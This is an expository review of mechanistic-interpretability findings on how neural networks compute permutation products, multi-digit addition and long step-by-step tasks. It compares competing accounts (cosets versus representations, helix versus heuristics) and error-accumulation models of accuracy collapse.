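Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅ and 100 on the 720 permutations of six objects. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign of a permutation, but they noticed that each embedding's contribution to a neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

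An example with three objects shows how such a neuron can work. Where ab sends object 3 depends only on where b sends 3 and where a sends the result. Suppose that a neuron has to detect whether ab sends 3 to place 1. It assigns the values 2, 0 and −2 to places 1, 2 and 3. It takes the value of the place that a sends to place 1 and subtracts the value of the place to which b sends 3.

| | a sends 1 to 1 | a sends 2 to 1 | a sends 3 to 1 |
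|---|---|---|---|
| b sends 3 to 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| b sends 3 to 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| b sends 3 to 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The total is zero exactly when the places match, that is, when ab sends 3 to 1. If the total is positive, ab does not send 3 to 1, so the neuron can lower the logits of all permutations that do. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so this neuron misses some of the cases where ab does not send 3 to 1. Stander and colleagues concluded that other neurons, with different numbers for the same cosets, cover those cases.

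With five objects, there are 25 questions of the form "does ab send i to j?", and together their answers identify ab. The networks also used other subgroups, including one with 20 elements in which no object stays in place under every element.

To find each neuron's subgroup, Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆. They measured how much a neuron's values varied within cosets relative to their overall variation. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1, the threshold for a coset neuron, and most of these scored below one-millionth. Removing the neurons above the threshold left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and the other two had accuracies of 98 and 99 per cent.

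### Why the same measurements fit both accounts

Any quantity that depends only on where b sends object 3 is a weighted sum of three entries of b's permutation matrix. That matrix splits into a constant part and the triangle representation, so the quantity is also a constant plus a weighted sum of entries of the triangle's matrices. Here the constant is zero because 2, 0 and −2 average to zero. Measuring how much of this embedding belongs to each irreducible representation would therefore show 100 per cent in the triangle and none in the sign, although the neuron uses only where b sends object 3.

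The same is true of five objects and the standard representation, and it affects each kind of evidence for the matrix account:

- **Embeddings.** A network that tracks where single objects go has embeddings that lie in the standard representation.
- **Activations.** The 25 yes-or-no facts about where ab sends each object are the entries of its permutation matrix. Recombining them gives the 4×4 matrix ρ(ab), so researchers can recover that matrix from a network that has only the facts.
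- **Ablations.** Removing ρ(ab) from the activations also removes these facts.
- **Logits.** The trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is one less than the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. Counting agreements and computing the trace therefore give the same ranking of answers.

Stander and colleagues proved more generally that a function constant on a subgroup's cosets can involve only certain irreducible representations, which depend on the subgroup.

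Their own causal tests had a similar weakness. They altered the networks in several ways and found that accuracy changed as the coset account predicted. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks that added modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so those networks could not have been using cosets.

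| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ (%) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.55 |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1 | 3.85 |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100 | 99.69 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100 | 99.88 |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88 | 49.8 |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98 | 83.2 |

The results go in the same direction in both columns. Stander and colleagues had stressed that using the absolute value reduced the loss, which the matrix account did not predict. Using the absolute value also reduced the loss in the modulo 53 case.

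Chughtai and colleagues took their method from work on modular addition, where researchers split functions into waves. For other groups, irreducible representations take the place of waves. Any function on a group can be split into them, so this analysis always gives its answer in terms of representations. Finding only two of the seven representations in the network was a real discovery, but it seemed to confirm that the network multiplied matrices because nobody had calculated what a network that tracked cosets would score on the same measurements. Stander and colleagues started with the same analysis and noticed the cosets only after they plotted the neurons' values directly.

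Each account leaves something unexplained. The representation account does not explain why a neuron's weights would be constant on cosets, since an arbitrary weighted sum of a representation's matrix entries usually isn't. For example, the triangle's character is 2 for the identity and 0 for a swap, although some coset contains both. The coset account does not explain why each neuron uses a single representation. The permutations of five objects that keep a particular pair together form a subgroup. Leaving out the constant, the function that picks out this subgroup is 56 per cent in one representation and 44 per cent in another. Neurons that used subgroups of this mixed kind still ended up using one representation, and Stander and colleagues could not say why.

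### A circuit that combines them

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. They found that the weights encode a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For three objects, these vectors are the corners of the triangle. In a network trained on permutations of four objects, they formed the corners of a tetrahedron. For the standard representation of S₅, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

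If B is such a set and d is a fixed direction, the circuit's logit for answer c is

−∑ uᵀρ(c)v × ReLU(uᵀρ(a)d − dᵀρ(b)v),

where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors u and v in B, with at least one neuron for each pair. The expression inside the ReLU is the difference in the table above. If u is corner 1 and v is corner 3, the neuron asks whether ab sends 3 to 1, and the numbers 2, 0 and −2 are the positions of the triangle's corners along d.

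The circuit works because all the neurons use the same direction, which the coset account did not specify. With three objects there are nine neurons. Each candidate answer c meets the condition for three of them, one for each object, and only those three can penalise it. Before ReLU, their three differences always add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and c loses points. All three are zero only when c = ab. The other five candidates lose 2 or 4 points, whatever a and b are, and the circuit needs no neurons with reversed signs.

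More generally, the logit for a candidate answer c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is correct. The correct answer's logit therefore exceeds the next highest by the same margin for every pair of inputs a and b.

The circuit also explains why networks learned the standard representation of S₅ much more often than the other irreducible representation with 4×4 matrices, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The standard representation's smallest set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other's smallest set has ten, so it needs 100. The six-dimensional representation, which no network in their 50 runs learned, would need 400 neurons, but only 128 were available. Another representation appeared in some runs even though a complete circuit for it would need 144 neurons, so networks may also learn incomplete circuits.

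This circuit and the trace formula predict somewhat different logits. In the three-object example, the character explains 80 per cent of the variance in the circuit's logits. A similar calculation for five objects and the five-vector set gives at most 57 per cent, whichever direction the circuit uses. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, the standard character explained about 79 per cent of the variance left after accounting for the sign, so that network probably did not run the simplest version of the circuit. Several copies of the circuit with different directions would fit the trace formula better.

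### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove that a network is accurate. Anyone can establish the accuracy of an S₅ network by running it on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A good explanation should provide a shortcut, much as knowing that a shape is symmetric saves measuring every side. Their program works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
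2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because the lead is the same for every pair, one pair is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones for each pair.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

A wrong explanation cannot make the guaranteed accuracy too high. It only makes the idealised network a poor match, so the limit in step 3 grows and the guarantee weakens.

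Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially always right. The proof took 0.75 seconds, and its speed advantage grows with the size of the group. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. The average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4 per cent.

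Most of the failures had a visible cause: either the direction d varied from neuron to neuron, or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. The other 45 also solved the task, and their neurons also followed single representations and cosets, but nobody knows exactly how those neurons work together. The faults were more common for other groups, affecting 48 per cent of networks for permutations of four objects and 78 per cent for the even permutations of five.

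A proof based on the coset account alone gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. This is weaker evidence against the account than it seems, because the account leaves many weights unspecified and the program had to allow for their worst possible values. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the researchers have not found a good way to turn the explanation into a proof.

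The time saved also excludes the work of finding the explanation. The automated search for the sets of vectors was unreliable, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the result with the best guarantee. Choosing the best result is legitimate because every guarantee is valid. With the search included, however, the procedure is not a faster way to measure accuracy. They also failed to obtain useful limits on the loss.

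### Why training finds single representations

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extended their analysis of modular addition to every finite group. They proved that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron in a simplified network ends up using a single irreducible representation. (If the representation involves complex numbers, the neuron also uses its mirror image, the complex conjugate.)

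The theorem also restricts how the neuron uses ρ. A neuron's weight for an element g could be any weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), which means 16 adjustable numbers for a 4×4 matrix. Training reduces this sum to the form uᵀρ(g)v, where u and v are vectors, and makes the neuron's output weights match the product of its two sets of input weights. Wu and colleagues had already observed both patterns in trained ReLU networks.

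The proof treats training as a process that increases a quantity measuring how well a neuron's three sets of weights fit together. This process can stop at many kinds of point, but He and colleagues showed that all except those with a single representation and the form uᵀρ(g)v are either unstable or reachable only from starting weights that have probability zero.

Unlike the networks that researchers had examined, the simplified network has neurons that square their input instead of using ReLU, and it trains on every pair, so the theory cannot address performance on new pairs. Training first adjusts the directions of the weights while their overall scale stays small, and then adjusts only the scale. The theorem applies to an approximation of the loss that is accurate when the logits are small. He and colleagues proved that real training stays close to the approximation for any fixed length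 of time if the scale is small enough, but the neurons reach their final form only as training time goes to infinity.

Their proof that the whole network gives right answers covers only groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter and which lack certain real-valued representations. For other groups they rely on experiments, including one on a group of 21 elements in which the network reached full accuracy and its neurons took the predicted form.

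The theory also makes a different prediction about which representations a network will learn. Random starting weights usually contain more of the high-dimensional representations, so more neurons should learn those, as they did in experiments on permutations of four objects. The S₅ networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained mostly learned the one-dimensional sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Those networks had few neurons and a penalty on large weights, which may have favoured representations that can be computed with fewer neurons and smaller weights.

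*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives a related result for networks that square their inputs. The features that neurons learn are peaks of an energy function, and each peak lies in one irreducible representation or a complex pair. The peaks are flat in at least one direction, so the weights can change somewhat without affecting the energy.

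Neither result predicts that weights will be constant on cosets. A weight of the form uᵀρ(g)v is constant on the cosets of a subgroup if the subgroup's matrices leave v unchanged, as they do for a corner of the triangle but not for most other vectors in the plane. The theorem of He and colleagues does not require v to have this property. It explains why neurons use single representations, which Stander and colleagues could not explain, but not why the weights take only a few distinct values, which is what led Stander and colleagues to cosets. ReLU or the penalty on large weights may be responsible, since the theorem covers neither.

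## Ordinary addition in small transformers and large language models

Ordinary addition has carries rather than a modulus at which numbers wrap around. A carry can make the first digit of the answer depend on the last digits of the numbers being added.

In 445 + 555, the units add up to 10, so a 1 carries into the tens. The tens add up to 9, and the carried 1 makes this 10, so another 1 carries into the hundreds, where the same thing happens. The answer is 1000, and its first digit is 1 only because the units reached 10. This is easy for a person working from right to left, but a transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to produce that 1 first.

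What a column does with a carry depends on the sum of its two digits:

- If the sum is 8 or less (45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits), the column never sends a carry to the left.
- If the sum is 10 or more (another 45 pairs), it always does.
- If the sum is exactly 9 (the other 10 pairs), it sends a carry only if it receives one.

Long chains of carries are rare, because every link needs a column that adds up to 9.

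### Carries in a one-layer network

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analysed a transformer with one layer and three attention heads, trained to add five-digit numbers on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions. To guide the analysis, they listed the subtasks that any correct method needs: add each column modulo 10, detect columns that reach 10, detect columns that make 9, and use this information to correct the digits further left. They expected the network to learn the column sums first, because the corrections are useless without them. In the middle digits, the loss did fall first on questions without carries, then on questions with them.

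Attention patterns and ablations showed where these steps take place. The network works out each digit one step before writing it, and removing all the heads at one step usually spoiled only one digit of the answer. At each step, one head reads the digit's own column, another reads the next column to the right, and the third reads the column after that. Removing the first of these heads raised the loss on carry-free questions from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to about 0.08. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP then looks up the answer in a memorised 60-entry table, but they did not test this.

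Such a network cannot follow a carry very far. For 445 + 555, it computes the thousands digit from only the hundreds and tens. Both columns sum to 9, so it misses the carry that starts in the units and answers 0000 instead of 1000. Quirke and Barez predicted a high loss on such chains of carries. Their training curves for questions with 9s stayed noisy, which is consistent with the network continuing to fail on these chains.

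The overall error rate gives a sharper test. The frequencies above imply that a carry must pass through two or more columns whose digits sum to 9 in about 1.35 per cent of random five-digit sums. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained a one-layer network of the same kind and counted 12,621 errors in a million questions, or 1.26 per cent.

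However, they describe the network's method more simply, as using only carries that start in the neighbouring column. For 555 + 446 (correct answer 1001), this simpler rule would give 901, while the original rule would give 1. The simpler rule would fail on about 17 per cent of random sums, so if the test questions were random, the measured error rate clearly fits the original rule better. A list of the network's wrong answers would provide a direct check.

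### Two layers and an uncertain carry

Adding a second layer reduced the one-layer network's loss, but adding heads or more examples of long chains did not noticeably reduce it. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, using numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They altered 60 per cent of the training data to make long chains and other hard cases more common.

Of these networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The network for 13-digit addition made one, and nine of the 16 addition-only networks made none. But a million random questions would hardly test the longest carry chains, because in ten-digit addition a carry travels from the units through all nine other columns about once in two billion random questions. Quirke and colleagues therefore also point to specific examples, such as 555,555,555 + 444,444,448 = 1,000,000,003.

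They derived an exact left-to-right method from the trained networks. It labels each column "carry", "no carry" or "uncertain", where a column is uncertain if its digits add up to 9. It combines two neighbouring labels by keeping the left one, unless that is uncertain, in which case it takes the right one. For 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain, so their combined label is too. The units are labelled "carry", so the label for all three columns is "carry" and the first digit of the answer is 1. The units column is never uncertain because it receives no carry, so every label is settled once the network has processed the whole question. Subtraction works the same way with borrowing, where a column is uncertain if its two digits are equal.

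An automated search found components for every subtask in all 27 accurate networks that could add, although the heads that performed a given subtask differed between networks. In one five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept only the 48 components the search had identified, out of 152, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The network retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, whereas with 48 randomly chosen components it retained none. In four networks, they also swapped activations so that only the deciding carry changed, and the only digit of the answer that changed was the one that depended on that carry.

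This is strong evidence for the method, at least in those four networks, but it does not show how the network selects the column that decides the carry. The search also missed some of the heads that the mixed networks use to subtract, because groups of heads did the same job and removing any one of them made no difference. The components it did identify kept only 19 to 66 per cent of the accuracy on subtraction. In the six-digit network, restoring about ten of the missed heads raised this to at least 94 per cent.

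Even these accurate networks contain a rule of thumb. In subtraction, the answer is more likely to be positive when the first number begins with 8 or 9. One mixed network uses that digit alone to start working out the sign, although this initial estimate is sometimes wrong.

### Numbers on circles in language models

Quirke's networks receive one digit at a time, but many language models receive a short number, such as 59, as a single token. Their input therefore does not separate the tens digit from the ones digit.

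Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the large language models GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024). The models correctly answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent, respectively, of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. These models are old, so their scores do not show what current models can do.

In GPT-J's activations for the numbers up to 360, Kantamneni and Tegmark found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, they also found a component that grows in a straight line. They added a wave with period 100, partly because the decimal system suggests it, and described each number a by nine values: a itself, together with

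cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each period puts the numbers on a circle. On the period-10 circle, for example, numbers with the same last digit share a point. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with those that the helix formula gives for another number. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to the new sum.

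| Replacement for the first number's activations | Largest rise in the logit at any layer |
|---|---|
| The actual activations for the other number | 8.34 |
| The helix formula (nine values) | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain why the helix works when the numbers are in order. The ordered helix did worse than the nine directions on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, so the activations probably contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

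In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring a and b together at the last token of the question, where the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b. Later MLPs turn that helix into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the Clock algorithm, which adds angles by multiplying sines and cosines, but they could not find the multiplication. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both represent numbers on circles and differ mainly in how they combine them, so the evidence supports the circular representation but doesn't settle which algorithm GPT-J uses.

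The circles also cannot fully explain GPT-J's addition, because all four periods divide 100, which puts 42 and 142 at the same place on every circle. To give different answers to 21 + 21 and 71 + 71, GPT-J needs other information about size, which the straight-line component could provide.

### Rules of thumb in single neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a different conclusion, that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than a single algorithm.

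Most of their analysis concerns Llama 3 8B and covers the four basic operations on numbers up to 1,000. They swapped activations between questions to find which components mattered. Together, these components accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on questions it had answered correctly. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the question. One neuron was most active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to patterns in a single number, such as whether it was even. For 226 − 68, each neuron whose rule applies adds a little to the logit of 158, and together these neurons make 158 the most likely answer. An automated procedure matched 91 per cent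 of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

Ablation showed that the rules contribute to the model's answers. Accuracy was 95 per cent before ablation. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on questions to which that type's rule applied, and by less on other questions. Accuracy fell no further partly because several other rules still supported each answer.

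The rules explain the model's mistakes much less well. On average, the questions it got wrong involved more of these neurons than the questions it got right, whereas they should have involved fewer if the model failed because too few rules applied. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly lower when the model was wrong. This is far from enough to predict which questions the model will get wrong or what it will answer, both of which the carry rule predicts for the one-layer network.

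Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as one part of a larger mechanism, but a neuron that follows a wave can also look as if it follows a rule. If the wave has period 2, the neuron seems to detect even numbers, and if the period is long, it seems to detect a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of 4,587 GPT-J neurons with waves and straight lines in a, b and a + b. When they put the fitted values into the model and ablated all the other neurons, it performed about 75 per cent as well as with the actual values. The wave and rule descriptions therefore overlap, much as the descriptions based on representations and cosets do in the permutation networks.

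Testing a wider range of numbers could show whether a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 follows a wave with period 100 or a rule for that range alone. If it follows the wave, it should also respond to results between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280.

### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. *Circuit Tracing* explains the method. Researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate the model's MLPs, then follow how the component's features influence one another on a particular question.

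*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that a model adds 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and another finds its last digit. The second path works like a lookup table. According to a review of the paper, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. The estimate can be rough because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate from 91 to 99 is closest to 95.

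When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the textbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, contrasts this with the paths inside the model. Claude's explanation is therefore poor evidence of its method. The two probably differ because the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it.

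The tracing follows one question at a time through an imitation of part of the model, so it does not show what share of Claude's additions use these paths.

### One adder for sums, months and weekdays

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire returned to Llama 3.1 8B. Its *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in layer 18 that adds numbers for several kinds of question. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

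The neurons use circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 6 + 8, the sums on these circles are 0, 4, 4 and 14. The model reuses its decimal circles and converts the result to a month afterwards. A researcher who started from the structure of the task would probably have looked for a circle with period 12 instead, since there are twelve months.

Goodfire found that individual neurons mostly belong to one circle and respond in similar ways across four tasks, which is hard to explain if each task has its own unrelated rules. Goodfire also changed the sum on all the circles while the model calculated which month comes sixteen months after August, and its answer changed accordingly.

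However, they had to make the circles many times larger than normal, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The experiment shows that the later layers can turn these circles into a month, but it is weaker evidence that those layers depend on the circles at their normal size.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The helix and the parallel paths similarly separate the last digit from the approximate size. In the helix, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 contain information about the last digit, while the period-100 circle and the line give the approximate size. The helix and the parallel paths would also produce similar wrong answers. They could be two descriptions of one method, although researchers found them in different models.

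| Supposed fault | Answer to 36 + 59 = 95 | Answer to 31 + 52 = 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten carry | 85 | 83, because there is no carry |
| Estimated size off by about ten | 85 or 105 | 73 or 93 |
| Period-100 circle off by a tenth of a turn, last digit right | 85 or 105 | 73 or 93 |

An answer of 85 to the first sum fits all three faults. Testing sums without a carry can rule out forgotten carries but cannot distinguish between the other two explanations. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that all three of their models struggled with larger numbers. Forgotten carries don't explain this, since the units digits are equally likely to produce a carry whatever the tens digits are.

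The dispute between the helix and the bag of heuristics is harder to resolve. Goodfire's results suggest that at least some of the neurons form an organised system. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for a + b had less effect on answers in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suggest that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. Circles could also supply the information that many narrow rules use, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

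Finding a plausible quantity inside a model does not show that the model uses it. In Darade and Thorat's 2026 study of digit networks, probes found the quotient that the formula had suggested, but the network did not use it along the route they tested. Blocking that route in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75 per cent, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 cut accuracy to 35 per cent. Most of the useful information had therefore passed along the route before layer 4, although probes could still read the quotient in later layers.

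Nikankin and colleagues found that probes can likewise read the correct answer from Llama 3 8B from layer 16 onwards, but this does not show how the model computed it. The replacement experiments with the helix are better evidence because they changed the model's answers, but they still do not show how the MLPs compute a + b from a and b.

Part of the difference between the small networks and the language models comes from how they tokenize numbers. Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 Google language model, represents each digit as a separate token, so it must combine columns in some way, as Quirke's networks do. Looking for "carry", "no carry" and "uncertain" labels in such a model would show whether the carry method also arises in models trained on more than arithmetic.

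## Error rates in long calculations

Language models make more mistakes as a calculation gets longer, even when every step is easy. They may lack a general method and rely on similarities to their training data. Or they may have a correct method but slip occasionally, and a longer calculation gives them more chances to slip. Accuracy would fall with length in both cases.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) favour the first explanation in *Faith and Fate*. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on tasks such as multi-digit multiplication and concluded that the models match parts of a problem to calculations seen in training, without necessarily learning to solve it systematically. A few correct digits are weak evidence that a model has learned to multiply, since the first and last digits of a product are easy to find without the rest. For example, 37 × 48 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56. But Dziri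 and colleagues also argue that small errors compound over many steps, which partly overlaps with the second explanation.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on tasks including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Beyond a certain number of disks, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point the models also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it made its first mistake before move 50.

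### Knowing the method and still failing

Perhaps the algorithm didn't help because the models had already learned it. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which similar models almost always wrote a correct program for the 15-disk puzzle, which takes at least 32,767 moves to solve. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, by asking models for one move at a time and choosing among several answers by vote. An outside program divided up the work, so this shows only that models can do the individual steps reliably.

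In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a plan. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

The chance of a mistake also rose from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation history. The more wrong totals they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, so a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Qwen3 models that wrote out their working before each answer did not have this problem.

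Models can therefore fail at a long task even when they know the method and can do each step. This does not fully explain the Hanoi results, because if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fixed chance of a slip on each move, it should have got about as far with 12 disks as with 10.

### The accumulated-error model

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) turn the second explanation into a formula in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, presented at the ICML conference. The paper covers tasks that have one right answer, use a small set of symbols and repeat a step that needs only a few of the tokens in the text.

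They imagine an *ideal model*, a transformer that does the task perfectly, and an *effective model*, a similar transformer that gives the same answers as the real language model, wrong ones included. Neither is a component that anyone has found inside a language model. Before choosing a token, each produces a vector, and the difference between the two vectors is the error. The derivation makes four assumptions:

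1. The effective model has the same design as the ideal one, with slightly different parameters.
2. It chooses a wrong token exactly when the length of the error vector exceeds a threshold τ.
3. The largest error vector in an answer has q components, one for each direction in which the model might plausibly go wrong. Over all inputs of a given length, each component follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v.
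4. The variance grows with the length c of the task: v = σ²c^(2α).

The fourth assumption is based on the idea that the model should attend to only a few tokens at each step but also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. If the resulting errors are all in the same direction, the total error grows in proportion to c, so α = 1. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel and the total grows like √c, so α = ½. Raju and Netrapalli use α = 1.

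An answer is right if its largest error stays below the threshold. With r = qσ²/τ², the probability of this is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate per token, and q, the number of directions. When q = 2 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

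The table compares this, for r = 0.001, with a model that has a fixed chance of a slip at each token. That chance is set to 1.3 per cent so that the two agree at c = 30.

| Length c | Accumulated error: accuracy (%) | Independent slips: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9 | 88 |
| 20 | 92 | 77 |
| 30 | 67 | 67 |
| 50 | 33 | 51 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 7 |

With accumulated error, accuracy stays near 100 per cent while the error is well below the threshold, then drops quickly. A sudden collapse therefore does not require a sudden change in how the model works. For large c, accuracy falls in proportion to c^(−αq), so with α = 1 and q = 2, doubling the length divides it by four. (The main text of the paper prints the exponent as −2αq, but the derivation in its appendix gives −αq.)

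### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear functions, a dynamic programming problem, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, binary addition, and decimal addition with and without a prescribed algorithm. The formula fit the data closely in nearly every case.

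For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave a rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move number written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed, falling to 50 per cent at about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro, as calculated from the fitted values of r and q. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning. But they always used ten disks and varied only the number of moves requested, so they did not test why adding disks should make the first mistake come earlier.

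They also used their explanation to design a better prompt. If models attend to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help, so they had Flash multiply numbers as polynomials, in which the digit in the hundreds place becomes the coefficient of x². The fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. According to the fitted curves, the length of number that Flash could multiply by a four-digit number with 50 per cent accuracy rose from about 8 digits to about 17, and Flash did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also spelled out more steps and told the model to check its conversions, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

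### The exception: plain addition

The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on plain addition at all, because that accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, no single effective model could describe Pro's behavior, and the first assumption would not hold.

To test this, they made Pro follow one method. The new prompt avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into a list of digits, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, carry, and reassemble the result. Pro's accuracy then matched the formula.

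In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) suggest another possible reason for the misfit. They gave several models 10,000 sums of numbers with up to 100 digits and found two common errors. One is misalignment, where the model shifts one number sideways, as if 345 + 678 were 3450 + 678. The other is a mistaken carry in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. Together they account for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

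Most of Pro's errors were misalignments. Pairing up the digits explicitly would prevent many of these, so the prescribed algorithm could have restored the fit even if Pro had not been switching between methods before. Misalignment can also make accuracy uneven. GPT-5, which receives digits in groups of three, was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Counting how many of Pro's wrong sums match a shifted addition would help separate the two explanations.

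### Why a good fit does not establish the mechanism

The experiments measured only accuracy, not attention, and any process in which errors build up to a threshold could produce a similar curve. It is also unclear from the data how the errors build up, because α = ½ (unrelated errors) and α = 1 (errors in the same direction) fit equally well when averaged over all tasks and models. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret. They also say that they chose the bell curve for simplicity.

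Even with α = 1, the fitted values of q are hard to interpret as a number of directions. For the chain of linear functions, q is 1.0 for Pro, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 13.9 for Flash, although all three models have the same task and possible answers. For Pro's addition with the prescribed algorithm, which was meant to defend the first assumption, q is 0.56, which would mean about half a direction.

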